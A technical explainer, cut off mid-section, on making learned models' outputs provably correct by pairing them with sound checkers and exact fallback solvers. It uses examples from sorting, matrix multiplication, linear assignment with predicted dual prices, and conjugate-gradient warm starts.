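# Guaranteeing the outputs of learned models with checkers and fallback solvers

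## How a predictor, a checker and a fallback together guarantee a correct answer

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from a derivation. It can answer in milliseconds where a classical algorithm takes seconds, and it can be right nearly always, but its training does not guarantee that any single answer is correct. Proving that a large model always answers correctly is very hard. The alternative is to treat the model as untrusted and use ordinary procedures to prevent any wrong answer from being returned.

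The guarantee requires a *specification*, an exact statement of which outputs are correct for each input. The *predictor* is the learned model, which proposes an output for a given input. The *checker* is a trusted procedure that takes the input and the proposed output and either accepts or rejects the proposal. The *fallback* is another trusted procedure, usually an older and slower algorithm, that supplies the output if the checker rejects the proposal.

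Sudoku has a simple, exact specification: keep the printed digits, and put each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in every row, column and box. *Position* (2026), which argues that neural networks need symbolic procedures alongside them, reports that a network called AKOrN, at its maximum computing budget, failed on 10.5% of puzzles of a kind outside its training data. A checker caught those failures and a conventional solver solved those puzzles instead, bringing the share of correct grids to 100%.

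### Two ways to join the parts

The simplest arrangement is to test and replace. The system runs the predictor, then runs the checker on the proposed answer. If the answer passes, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system discards it and runs the fallback to solve the problem from scratch.

Solvers that work by improving a guess allow the predictor, checker and fallback to be combined more closely. The predictor supplies a starting point, called a *warm start*, in place of the solver's default. The solver then runs as usual until its own stopping test holds, so the stopping test serves as the checker and the solver's remaining steps serve as the fallback. For example, Newton's method finds √2000 by repeatedly replacing a guess g with the average of g and 2000/g, and stops once g² is within 0.00001 of 2000. This takes nine rounds from a default guess of 2000 and two from a predicted guess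 of 45. A poor prediction of one million takes more rounds than the default but still ends at 44.72.

Some predictions break the method. A guess of 0 makes the first division impossible. A guess of −45 leads to −44.72, which passes the stopping test even if the user wanted the positive root. So a warm start needs either a solver that reaches a correct answer from every starting point it may receive, or a step that turns bad starting points into legal ones. *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts* (2026) adds such a step to an exact solver, so the network affects only how fast the solver converges.

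### The basic result

Call the input x, the predictor P, the checker C and the fallback F. The system computes y = P(x). If C accepts the pair (x, y), the system returns y, and otherwise it returns F(x). Suppose that

- the checker is *sound*: whenever C accepts (x, y), the output y is correct for x;
- the fallback is correct: F(x) is a correct output for every x;
- C and F finish on every input, and a time limit cuts off P if it runs too long, which counts as a rejection.

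Then the system returns a correct output for every input x and every predictor P.

The system returns a correct output for any input x and any predictor P. The checker C always finishes, so it either accepts or rejects P(x). If it accepts, the system returns P(x), which is correct because C is sound. If it rejects, the fallback F finishes and the system returns F(x), which is correct by the assumption on F. *Position* proves the same result for a system that lets the predictor try several times, with diagnostics from the checker between attempts, before the solver takes over. With a warm start, the solver stops from every starting point, and only when its test holds, so its output is correct if the test is sound.

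The proof assumes nothing about P, so the result holds even if the predictor's weights are corrupted, its inputs are unlike anything in its training data, or someone has trained it to fool the checker. This is a *per-instance guarantee*, meaning that it holds for each output. A *statistical guarantee* concerns the error rate over many inputs from a stated distribution, and it no longer holds if that distribution changes.

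Improving the predictor can lower its measured failure rate, but it does not guarantee that every output is correct. *Position* collects results on a travelling-salesman problem with 100 stops and time windows, where one neural method produced infeasible routes 38.22% of the time, a later one 6.96%, and a third 0.03% within ten refinement steps. Three infeasible routes in ten thousand may be acceptable for parcel delivery, but that is a measured rate and could be different in another city.

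If an input has no solution, F has nothing correct to return, so the assumption on the fallback fails unless the specification also admits "no solution exists" as an output. *Position* therefore allows a verified proof of unsatisfiability in place of an answer.

### Soundness, completeness and abstention

Soundness is easy to get wrong even for a simple task. *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms* (Gyurova, 2015) gives sorting as an example. Given the list 1, 5, 2, a checker that tests only whether the output is in order accepts 1, 2, 4. A checker that also tests whether each output element occurs in the input rejects that list but still accepts 1, 2, 2. To be sound, the checker must also compare how often each element occurs in the input and the output. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) notes that an untrusted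 program may alter the input, so the checker needs a protected copy or some way to monitor changes.

A checker is *complete* if it accepts every correct output, which the proof above does not require. When an incomplete checker rejects a correct prediction, the fallback still computes a correct output, and only time is lost. Gyurova makes the same point about a system whose untrusted part is overclocked hardware rather than a learned model, where incompleteness "will only affect performance" because a reliable machine redoes the work. Even a checker that rejects everything is sound and keeps the system correct, but the fallback then runs on every input and the predictor saves no time. Completeness alone does not guarantee correct outputs, since a checker that accepts everything is complete.

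A checker can make outputs sound without discarding many good predictions. *CASP* (2026) reports an experiment on set cover, the problem of choosing a small collection of sets that together contain every element. A learned model marks variables that a good solution probably does not need, and deleting them leaves a smaller problem. Deleting every marked variable without checking it gave infeasible outputs on 10 of 30 test problems at a prediction threshold of 0.3, on 5 at 0.5 and on none at 0.7. Even at 0.7, 17% of the outputs were suboptimal. With a verifier, no output was infeasible at any threshold, and the share of the problem pruned fell only from 0.932 to 0.931.

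A system without a fallback can still be sound. It returns the prediction if the checker accepts it and otherwise *abstains*, returning no answer. As long as the checker is sound, every answer the system returns is still correct. How often it answers depends entirely on the predictor and the checker's completeness.

When a checker rejects an output, running the algorithm again sometimes helps. McConnell and colleagues consider a randomised algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 3/4 on every input. Rerunning it until a deterministic checker accepts the output guarantees a correct answer and takes at most 4/3 runs on average. Learned predictors seldom have a guaranteed minimum success probability on every input, and a network without randomness returns the same rejected output every time, so a retry loop needs a limit on attempts and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

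The guarantee requires a checker that can be proved sound, which rules out a language model as the checker. *Trust but Verify* (2026) disclaims formal soundness and completeness for its own. In the worst case, learning a checker that never accepts wrongly also involves many wrong rejections. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies a learner that must find the right verifier among a finite class of candidates. If the learner may both accept and reject wrongly, the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, to about ten for a thousand candidates. If it must stay sound throughout, some classes force it to make one mistake fewer than there are candidates, or 999 for a thousand, all of them rejections of correct reasoning.

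### What the arrangement costs in time

Let the prediction take time t_p, the check t_c and the fallback t_f, and let *a* be the acceptance rate, the share of inputs on which the checker accepts. Every input pays for the prediction and the check, and a share 1 − a also pays for the fallback:

expected time = t_p + t_c + (1 − a) × t_f

Suppose the prediction takes t_p = 2 ms, the check t_c = 5 ms and the fallback t_f = 100 ms. If a fraction a of proposals pass the check, the expected time is 7 + 100 × (1 − a) ms, against 100 ms for the solver alone. The two times are equal when a = (t_p + t_c) / t_f, which is 7% here, so a predictor whose proposals fail nine times in ten would still save time on average. At a = 80% the expected time is 27 ms, almost four times faster than the solver.

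An incomplete checker lowers *a* and increases the expected time, but the answers remain correct. If the predictor is right on 90% of inputs and the checker accepts only half of its correct outputs, *a* drops to 45% and the expected time rises to 62 ms.

The average time can mislead in two ways. First, at a = 80%, one input in five takes 107 ms, which is longer than it would have taken without a learned model. An engineer with a hard deadline has to plan for 107 ms, so the 27 ms average doesn't help. Second, t_f in the formula is the fallback's average time on the *rejected* inputs, which may well be the hard ones. If the solver takes 200 ms on average for these, the expected time at 80% acceptance is 47 ms.

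The formula applies to test and replace. With a warm start, the total time is the prediction time plus the time the solver needs from the predicted point. If the prediction is bad, the solver can take longer from that point than from its default start.

### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

The sum above works only if the check takes much less time than the fallback, which is not guaranteed in advance. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, note that every computable problem has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares the answers. They therefore require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem. Many problems have such checkers. On instances of practical size, Gyurova puts the solver's running time at 35 times the checker's for sorting, about ten thousand times for systems of linear equations and about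 a million times for linear programming. Even for sorting, the check takes only about 3% of the solving time.

Matrix multiplication shows clearly where the saving comes from, because it involves no search. Let A, B and C be n × n matrices, where C is a prediction of the product AB. Multiplying A by B in the schoolbook way takes n³ multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test that checks C without computing AB. The test draws a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1 at random, computes Br, A(Br) and Cr, and accepts C if A(Br) = Cr. Each of these three steps multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes n² multiplications, so the test takes 3n². For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

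If C = AB, the test always accepts, so it is complete. If C ≠ AB, the difference D = AB − C has a row z with a non-zero entry, say in position j. With the other entries of r fixed, the product of z and r is a constant plus z_j × r_j. Since z_j is not zero, the two possible values of r_j give different results, at most one of which is zero. So with probability at least 1/2, Dr is not zero and the test rejects. In k repetitions with fresh vectors, a wrong matrix passes every time with probability at most 1/2^k. Twenty repetitions bring this below one in a million, and for n = 1,000 they take about a seventeenth as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

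A small example shows that the bound of 1/2 is tight. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). Suppose the predictor proposes (4, 5) as the second row instead. The check misses the error with the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0), because their second entry multiplies the wrong column by 0, and catches it with (0, 1) and (1, 1).

The system is now correct on each input except with probability at most 1/2^k. This probability is over the checker's random draws, not over the inputs, so the bound still holds for every predictor, provided that the predictor has no access to r when it produces C. A predictor with access to r could construct a wrong matrix that passes the check.

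### Program checkers and certifying algorithms

Computer scientists worked out these ideas for ordinary programs with bugs, well before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) started the theory of *program checkers*. As Kompella and Adleman restate the definition, a checker receives a program P, an input and a confidence parameter k, and may run P on other inputs. If P is wrong on the given input, the checker must answer "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. If P is right on *all* inputs, it must answer "correct" with at least that probability. If P is right on the given input but wrong on some others, the checker may give either answer.

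The checker can run P on other inputs and test the answers against one another. For example, a program for modular powers should satisfy aᵇ · aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ for a random f, and Kompella and Adleman build a fast checker from identities like this. A checker is guaranteed to accept a program's answers if the program is right on all inputs. A learned predictor almost never is, so the checker may reject some of its correct predictions. The guarantee that the checker catches errors still holds, and correctness depends on that guarantee.

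McConnell and colleagues instead use a *certifying algorithm*, which returns its output with a *certificate*, extra data that lets a checker confirm the output without solving the problem again. For example, a certifying algorithm for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 returns 18, with the numbers 4 and −5 as the certificate. The checker confirms that 18 divides both inputs and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 divides the left-hand side, so it also divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. The user does not need to know how the program found 4 and −5, or why such numbers always exist.

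Certificates are close to indispensable for yes-or-no questions. McConnell and colleagues observe that a fast checker given only the input and the answer would also be a fast solver, because one could try "yes", then "no", and return whichever it accepts. Their example is whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. Such a colouring certifies a yes, and a cycle with an odd number of edges certifies a no.

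Not every problem has short certificates in the strict sense. McConnell and colleagues show that a yes-or-no problem with polynomial-length certificates that can be checked in polynomial time must lie in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems in which every yes and every no has a short proof. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) weakens the notion of proof so that every computation has a short certificate, given a random oracle (an idealised source of random values) or a new complexity assumption.

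Somebody still has to trust the checker's code. McConnell and colleagues rely mainly on the checker being short. In LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn and Näher developed, the program for maximum matchings in graphs has 280 lines and its checker has 26. A formal proof of the checker gives stronger assurance, but the proof tool may depend on other things that have to be trusted. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents build checkers for untrusted solvers and verify the checkers with a tool called Verus, which itself depends on a solver, z3. The paper's remedy is to certify every answer from z3 as well, and to count a query as certified only if the checkers accept it. Even then, a correct checker only shows that an answer meets the specification, which may not match what the user intended.

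Five questions pin down what any system of this kind delivers. For the matrix product with Freivalds' test, the answers are these:

- What does the model predict? A matrix C that should equal AB.
- What does the checker test? Whether A(Br) = Cr for k random vectors r.
- What takes over after a rejection? Ordinary multiplication of A and B.
- What does the guarantee cover? Each single product, whatever the predictor, with an error probability of at most 1/2^k.
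- What does it assume? Exact arithmetic, random vectors that the predictor cannot foresee, and correct code for the test and the multiplication.

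## Assigning tasks with predicted prices and an exact solver

Suppose a firm has N workers and N tasks, and knows what each worker would charge for each task. The *linear assignment problem* is to give each worker a different task at the lowest total cost. The input is a square table C, where C_ij is the cost of giving task j to worker i. Tracking software solves this problem to match people between consecutive video frames, and logistics planners solve it to match supplies with destinations.

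Twenty workers can be matched to twenty tasks in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways, so trying them all is impractical. Exact algorithms need far less work, but in the worst case their running time grows with the cube of the number of workers, so doubling the workers multiplies the time by eight. A warm start can reduce that time without making the answer wrong, because the algorithm stops only when it has proved that its assignment is the cheapest.

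### Prices that prove an assignment optimal

The proof consists of a price u_i for each row of the table and a price v_j for each column. Prices may be negative. They are legal if no row price and column price add up to more than the cost where they meet:

u_i + v_j ≤ C_ij for every i and j

A complete assignment uses each row once and each column once, so summing this inequality over its N entries gives the total of all the prices on the left and the cost of the assignment on the right. No assignment can therefore cost less than the total of any set of legal prices, and an assignment whose cost equals such a total is optimal.

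Finding the legal prices with the highest total is called the *dual* problem, and the original problem is the *primal*. Linear programming theory guarantees that the highest total equals the cost of the best assignment, so every table has a proof of this kind.

The *reduced cost* of an entry is C_ij − u_i − v_j, which is zero or more if the prices are legal. The primal and dual totals are equal exactly when every entry in the assignment has a reduced cost of zero. A solver can therefore look for a complete assignment among the zeros, and change the prices if there is none. The final prices are a certificate in the sense of the previous section, because anyone can use them to confirm the result with N² comparisons and two sums.

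### Predicting half of the prices

*Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts*, by Ilay Yavlovich and colleagues, uses a neural network called RowDualNet to predict only the N row prices. A network that predicts the assignment itself may give two workers the same task, and its output then needs repair.

For each row, the system computes 21 numbers, including the row's lowest, highest and average cost, the share of tasks within 10% of the lowest cost, and how often this worker has the lowest cost for a task. RowDualNet turns these numbers into a first estimate of the row's price. It then refines the estimate using the few columns where C_ij minus that estimate is smallest, since the worker's eventual task is probably among them. RowDualNet's memory use grows only in proportion to N, whereas networks that store data for every pair of worker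 and task run out of memory at around 2,000 workers.

The column prices need no prediction. Given the row prices, the system sets each column price as high as the legality condition allows:

v_j = min_i (C_ij − u_i)

This step, which Yavlovich and colleagues call the Min-Trick, takes one pass over the table. The system then passes both sets of prices to the Jonker-Volgenant algorithm, a standard exact solver from the 1980s, to use in place of its own starting prices. Normally, the solver computes its starting prices with quick rules and matches as many workers as it can on zeros. It then runs a shortest-path search through the table for each worker still without a task, and these searches take most of the time.

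A table with two workers shows what good and bad predictions do.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Worker 2 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the network predicts row prices of 1 and 2. The Min-Trick then gives column prices v₁ = min(4 − 1, 2 − 2) = 0 and v₂ = min(1 − 1, 3 − 2) = 0, so the four prices add up to 3. The reduced costs are (3, 0) in the first row and (0, 1) in the second. The two zeros form a complete assignment, with task 2 for worker 1 and task 1 for worker 2. Its cost is 1 + 2 = 3, which equals the sum of the prices, so the assignment is optimal and needs no further work from the solver.

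Now suppose the network predicts 5 and 0. The Min-Trick gives v₁ = min(−1, 2) = −1 and v₂ = min(−4, 3) = −4, so the total is 5 + 0 − 1 − 4 = 0. These prices are legal, but they give a lower bound of only 0 on the cost of any assignment. The reduced costs are (0, 0) and (3, 7), so both zeros are in worker 1's row. The solver raises worker 2's price by 3, the smallest reduced cost in worker 2's row. This makes the entry for task 1 zero, and the solver can give task 1 to worker 2 and task 2 to worker 1. The prices now add up to 3, which equals the cost of this assignment. With the bad prediction, the solver needs one extra search to reach the same answer.

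### Why every prediction leads to an optimal assignment

The network can return any N finite numbers as the row prices u_i. The Min-Trick then sets each column price v_j to the smallest value of C_ij − u_i in column j, so v_j ≤ C_ij − u_i for every row i. This inequality is the legality condition, so the solver always starts from legal prices.

From there, the solver keeps the prices legal and ensures that every assigned worker has a task with zero reduced cost. Each search starts from a worker without a task and finds the path to a free task with the smallest total reduced cost. The solver adjusts the prices so that every reduced cost on the path becomes zero and none anywhere becomes negative, then reassigns tasks along the path so that one more worker has a task. After at most N searches, every worker has a task with zero reduced cost, so the cost of the assignment equals the total of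 the prices and the assignment is optimal.

Like the general proof in the previous section, this one assumes nothing about the predictor, but it requires the Min-Trick. If the system combined the row prices 5 and 0 with column prices of 0, the total would be 5, more than the cheapest assignment costs, and the prices would no longer prove anything. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and correct solver code, including the wrapper that Yavlovich and colleagues wrote to put their prices into the solver's memory. They checked the costs on every test table and found that all of them matched the optimum.

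### A fallback that protects speed

The arrangement also has a fallback, but without it a poor prediction would still lead to the right assignment, though perhaps slowly. The paper's lay summary calls the fallback a "built-in safety net" that ignores poor predictions, which could wrongly suggest that correctness depends on it.

Before starting the solver, the system computes ρ, the average number of entries per row whose reduced cost is zero, up to a small tolerance. If ρ is below 1.2, the system discards the prediction and lets the solver compute its own starting prices. The idea is that a table with few zeros leaves many workers unmatched at the start, so the solver needs many searches. Yavlovich and colleagues chose 1.2 by testing on a separate set of tables.

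The Min-Trick puts at least one zero in every column, so ρ is never below 1. In the example above, both predictions give two zeros for two rows, so ρ = 1 and the system would reject both, even though the prices 1 and 2 are optimal. Row prices of 1 and 3 are also optimal, but they give three zeros, so ρ = 1.5 and they pass. The test uses only the number of zeros, not their positions.

The check can also accept a useless prediction. Suppose two of 1,000 workers have identical costs and the network predicts the same price for both, which is far too high. Every column then has its minimum in these two rows, which makes 2,000 zeros and ρ = 2. The prediction passes easily, but only two workers can get a task from those zeros, and the solver has to search for assignments for the other 998.

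If the test misses a bad prediction like this, the solver still finishes with an optimal assignment and its worst-case time still grows with N³, but it could still take several times longer than the ordinary solver, however large N is. Yavlovich and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that for large N the total time approaches that of the ordinary solver even if the test never catches a bad prediction. In their own experiments, the solver was consistently slower from random row prices than from its usual start. A prediction that the test rejects does add little to the total time on large, hard tables, because the prediction and the test take time proportional to at most N² log N.

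Some evidence suggests that the test is useful in practice. When the researchers switched off the fallback and added random noise to optimal prices, ρ fell as the solver's time rose. The fallback rarely took over in the main experiments.

### How much time the predictions save

Yavlovich and colleagues trained one network on more than 1,700 synthetic tables with 512 to 3,072 rows, using an exact solver to compute the target prices. They tested it on tables with up to 16,384 rows. The baselines were two exact solvers that start without predictions. One is in SciPy, a widely used Python library, and the other is LAP, an optimised C++ implementation.

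The synthetic tests used ten new tables for each size and type. In *dense* tables, every cost is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In *block-structured* tables, workers and tasks belong to groups, and each cost depends mostly on the worker's group and the task's group. At 16,384 rows, the warm start was on average about 2 times faster than SciPy and 2.5 times faster than LAP on dense tables. On block-structured tables, it was about 2.25 times faster than SciPy and nearly 4 times faster than LAP.

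The researchers got the figure of 4 by averaging the speedups for each table, which favours large values. For example, if one run were four times faster and another four times slower, the average speedup would be 2.1. LAP's times on block-structured tables varied widely, and the researchers report a median speedup of about 2.4.

The gain comes from doing fewer searches. The solver's usual start matches about 26% of the workers before the first search, while starting from the predicted prices matches about 76%. That leaves 24% of the workers needing a search instead of 74%, roughly two thirds fewer.

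There was no speedup at 512 rows, because preparing the prediction took a third of the total time. The speedup was also small on tables with many forbidden pairs, because the ordinary solver is already quick on them. It was about 2.5 with 10% of the entries removed and approached 1 as that share rose towards 90%.

The network had seen no real data in training, but it also helped on real tables. For seven cities, the researchers sampled 10,000 locations from OpenStreetMap and used road distances as costs. The warm start was 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than SciPy and 1.3 to 1.8 times faster than LAP. On tables from a video-tracking dataset, whether it helped depended on size. These are the mean times over 30 runs, in seconds:

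| Rows | Warm start | LAP | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 4,000 | 0.258 | 0.100 | 0.188 |
| 6,000 | 0.565 | 0.471 | 0.633 |
| 10,000 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 4.60 |
| 16,000 | 8.02 | 9.63 | 18.96 |

LAP without prediction was faster for up to 6,000 rows. A video frame rarely contains thousands of people, so most tracking software would do better without the network. The paper also recommends the method for real-time use because its running times vary less around their mean. But meeting a deadline depends on the slowest run, which at 16,000 rows took 20.1 seconds both with the warm start and with LAP.

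The two sides also used different hardware. The network and the Min-Trick ran on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics processor, while the baselines used only the CPU. The reported times include moving the table between the two processors. On the largest dense tables, the exact solver took 93% of the total time, and it always ran on the CPU, so the graphics processor cannot explain a twofold speedup. Without a graphics processor, though, preparing the prediction would take longer, and the method would become faster than the baselines only at larger table sizes.

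As a simpler alternative to the network, the researchers tried improving the prices directly with subgradient ascent, a classical method that raises the price total in small steps. They gave it as much time as the network's forward pass. It sped up the solver by a factor of about 1.5 on the synthetic tables, compared with 2.5 for the network, and slowed the solver down on the tracking data.

### Where learned prices came from

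*Faster Matchings via Learned Duals* (Dinitz, Im and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of learning prices for an exact solver. The paper considers a firm that solves a similar problem every day, with the same workers and tasks but different costs. Its predictor is much simpler than a neural network. For each worker and each task, it uses the median of the optimal prices from past days.

This method also predicts the column prices, so the predicted prices may break the legality condition on today's costs. Dinitz and colleagues repair them by lowering prices in a single pass through the table. The repair can at most triple the prediction's error, which is the sum of the distances between the predicted and optimal prices over all rows and columns.

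The solver then starts from the repaired prices. If the zeros do not contain a complete assignment, some group of workers has zeros in fewer tasks than there are workers in the group. The solver raises the prices of these workers and lowers the prices of those tasks by the same amount, which increases the total. When all costs and prices are whole numbers, the total grows by at least 1 each time. The number of rounds therefore cannot exceed the gap between the starting total and the optimal one, which is never more than the error. With n workers and tasks together and m permitted pairs, the running time is, up to logarithmic factors,

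m√n × min(error, √n)

If the error is large, the minimum gives the running time of the ordinary Hungarian method, roughly m × n. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the error is below √n, which is a strict requirement. With 10,000 workers and tasks, the error has to stay below 100, so at least 9,900 of the whole-number prices must be exactly right. In practice, the method worked with much less accurate predictions. With 20 past examples to learn from, it cut the number of rounds by more than half on four of five real datasets.

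Yavlovich and colleagues tested the median predictor on their own tables and found almost no gain on the dense ones and a slowdown on the block-structured ones. The dense result was to be expected, because the costs are new random numbers for each table and a worker's past prices therefore contain nothing useful about the next one. They also describe the earlier repair step as computationally demanding, but both it and the Min-Trick take time proportional to the size of the table. The Min-Trick's practical advantage is that a graphics processor can handle all columns at once.

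*Rethinking Warm-Starts with Predictions*, by Sakaue and Oki, points out that optimal prices are never unique, since adding 10 to every row price and subtracting 10 from every column price leaves all reduced costs unchanged. In the two-worker example, row prices are optimal whenever they differ by at most 2, so they are not unique even if their average is fixed. A perfect prediction can therefore have a large measured error if the bound uses different optimal prices. Sakaue and Oki instead measure the distance to the nearest optimal prices, prove a time bound for that distance, and show how to learn predictions that make it small.

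The solver stops only when the zeros contain a complete assignment, and the exactness proof shows that this is a sound check. A later paper, *CASP*, is therefore wrong to list the learned prices of Dinitz and colleagues among predictions "committed without a verifier", where a mistake silently destroys optimality. The experiment that *CASP* cites in support deletes variables in two other problems and does not use learned prices. The criticism would apply to a system that used predicted prices to *delete* entries. If such a system kept only the zeros after the prediction (5, 0), worker 2 would have no task left.

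### Guarantees on running time

The work of Dinitz and colleagues belongs to a field called *algorithms with predictions*, which studies what an algorithm can gain from predictions that may be wrong. An algorithm is *consistent* if it performs very well when the prediction is accurate, and *robust* if it keeps its classical worst-case bound when the prediction is completely wrong. For an exact solver, both properties concern only running time, because the answer is always optimal. The bound above has both properties because the first term of the minimum is small when the error is small, and the second term limits the running time when the error is large.

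*Minimum-Cost Network Flow with Dual Predictions* (Chen, Yao and Yin, 2026) proves bounds of this kind for a more general problem, *minimum-cost flow*. The aim is to ship all the goods through a network, from places with a supply to places with a demand, as cheaply as possible. Each edge has a capacity and a cost per unit. Assignment is the special case in which each worker supplies one unit and each task demands one.

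The dual of this problem has one price per node, and the capacities make every set of node prices valid, so the predicted prices need no repair. ε-relaxation, an algorithm from 1986, starts from these prices and allows the optimality conditions to fail by a small amount ε while it runs. With whole-number costs, the final flow is exactly optimal if ε is less than 1 divided by the number of nodes.

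Before the algorithm starts, Chen and colleagues shift the predicted prices so that the lowest is 0 and cut off any price above (n − 1) × C, where n is the number of nodes and C the largest edge cost. Some optimal prices always lie in this range, so the step never discards anything useful, and it puts a limit on how wrong the prediction can be. Let e be the largest error at any single node. The running time is then at most proportional to

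min(n³ × e, n⁴ × C)

A refinement called cost scaling, which solves the problem first with coarse costs and then with finer ones, improves this to

min(n³ × log e, n³ × log(nC))

The logarithm makes the algorithm much less sensitive to errors, but it also limits the gain from a good prediction. With a million nodes and costs up to 1,000, reducing the largest error to 1,000 lowers the logarithm from about 30 to about 10, so the bound improves by a factor of three. Cost scaling also has to start at a scale that matches the error, which nobody knows in advance. The algorithm can try one scale after another without worsening the theoretical bound, but in practice Chen and colleagues suggest tuning the starting scale on past predictions.

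In experiments on road networks with 260,000 to 2 million nodes, ε-relaxation ran 12.74 times faster on average when given one fixed set of prices learned from ten versions of each network with altered costs. For routing wires from pins to the edge of a circuit board, a neural network predicted the prices from a map of the board, which made the algorithm 1.64 times faster on average.

These speedups compare ε-relaxation with and without a prediction. Many practitioners would instead use network simplex, another exact algorithm, and the gain over it depends on the problem. On one group of road networks with 261,155 nodes, ε-relaxation took 113 seconds without a prediction and 18 seconds with one, while network simplex took 20 seconds without learning. On the hardest group, with 2 million nodes, ε-relaxation took 2,248 seconds without a prediction and 238 seconds with one, while network simplex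 took 1,128 seconds.

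## Solving physical equations from a predicted starting point

The assignment solver in the previous section stops only when it has proved its answer optimal. Solvers for physical equations usually stop sooner, once a candidate satisfies the equations to within a chosen tolerance. A learned model can supply their starting point in the same way, and the final answer must still pass the stopping test whatever the model predicted. But a candidate can pass that test and still be some distance from the true physical answer.

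### From a differential equation to a linear system

Suppose a heater warms a metal rod of length 1 whose ends stay at temperature 0. The steady temperature u(x) satisfies the one-dimensional *Poisson equation*, −u″(x) = f(x), where f is the heat supplied at each point. In two and three dimensions, the same equation describes electric potentials and the pressure in a fluid.

A computer can store u only at finitely many points. With grid points a distance h apart, differences between neighbouring values approximate the second derivative, and the equation at point i becomes

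(−u_{i−1} + 2u_i − u_{i+1}) / h² = f_i

With h = 1/4, the rod has three interior points, which gives three linear equations in three unknowns. They form the system Ax = b, where x lists the unknown temperatures, the matrix A holds the coefficients and b holds the supplied heat. For a square plate with a 512 × 512 grid, x has about 262,000 entries. Engineers often use *finite elements* instead, which divide an object into small pieces of flexible shape, but these also lead to a system Ax = b.

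Elimination needs too much time and memory for many systems of this size, so large codes tend to use iterative methods. *Conjugate gradients* works for symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues, which include those for heat flow and for elastic solids. It has four steps:

1. Compute the *residual* r = b − Ax, the amount by which x fails to satisfy the equations.
2. Move x along a search direction, at first the residual itself, by the distance that reduces the error most. (The method measures error in a norm that depends on A.)
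3. Update the residual and choose a new direction that does not undo earlier progress.
4. Stop if the size of r divided by the size of b is below the tolerance. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Each round multiplies A by a vector once. In exact arithmetic, the method needs no more rounds than there are unknowns to reach the solution from any starting point, and it usually meets the tolerance much earlier.

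The default starting point is x = 0. For a warm start, a *neural operator* predicts x instead. This network takes a whole function as input, such as the heat supply f, and returns an approximate solution at every grid point. Researchers train it on many random inputs, either with solved examples or, without them, by minimising a physical energy that is lowest for the true solution.

The residual test is the checker. The solver can start from any vector of finite numbers, so the prediction needs no repair step like the Min-Trick. But the test must compare the residual with b rather than with the starting residual. If the solver stops when the residual has fallen to a millionth of its starting size, a prediction whose residual is 1,000 times as large as b lets it stop at a thousandth of the size of b instead of a millionth.

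### What a small residual guarantees

Let x* be the exact solution of the linear system. The residual is b − Ax = A(x* − x), so it is the error multiplied by A. If A shrinks some directions much more than others, a large error in one of those directions leaves only a small residual. The *condition number* κ measures this effect. For the matrices here, it is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and

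relative error ≤ κ × relative residual

When κ = 10⁴ and the relative residual is 10⁻⁶, the relative error can be as large as 1%. For example, the system x₁ = 1 and 0.0001 × x₂ = 0 has κ = 10⁴ and the solution (1, 0). The candidate (1, 0.01) has a relative residual of 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 0.01, which reaches the 1% bound.

The residual test is therefore sound for the specification "the relative residual is below the tolerance". Guaranteeing an error below 1% requires a tolerance of at most 0.01/κ, and therefore an upper bound on the condition number κ. For the Poisson equation, κ roughly quadruples each time the grid spacing halves, and it is about 10⁵ on a 512 × 512 grid.

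Published tolerances are often looser than this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Finite Element Method*, mostly stop at a relative residual of 10⁻³, and they measured an error of about 10⁻³ on their test problems. With κ = 10⁴, however, the bound at this tolerance would allow an error ten times the size of the solution.

Learned methods that try to make the residual small can also leave a large error. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*, compared several such methods that adjust their predictions at run time, and found low residuals but high errors on ill-conditioned problems. Their own network takes the residual as an input and applies a fixed number of corrections. It reached the same low residual from very different starting points, but the errors differed.

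Rounding limits how far the error can fall. Standard double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits, so relative rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying this by κ gives a rough estimate of the best accuracy to expect. For κ = 10⁴ the result is 10⁻¹², which rarely matters, but for κ = 10¹² it is 10⁻⁴. Rounding also affects the residual. Conjugate gradients usually updates it with a formula that takes less computation than b − Ax, and rounding errors make the updated value gradually depart from the true one. A checker should therefore recompute b − Ax before it accepts x.

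No residual test detects *discretisation error*, the difference between the solution of Ax = b and the solution of the original differential equation. Suppose the heat supply on the rod is f(x) = π² sin(πx). The true temperature is then sin(πx), which is 1 in the middle. With h = 1/4, the exact solution of the three linear equations has zero residual, but its value in the middle is 1.053, which is 5.3% too high. With h = 1/8, the error falls to 1.3%. Engineers check whether a grid is fine enough by repeating the calculation on finer grids and seeing how much the answer changes.

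Wang and colleagues compute the energy in their training objective with finite elements on a mesh. The displacements that minimise this energy are the ordinary finite-element solution for that mesh, so the network's training target still has discretisation error, although they suggest that training on the physical equations instead of solved examples avoids it. However the network is trained, a solver that starts from its prediction converges to the solution of Ax = b, with whatever discretisation error that solution has.

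### How many iterations a better start can save

For conjugate gradients, a standard result bounds the error after k iterations:

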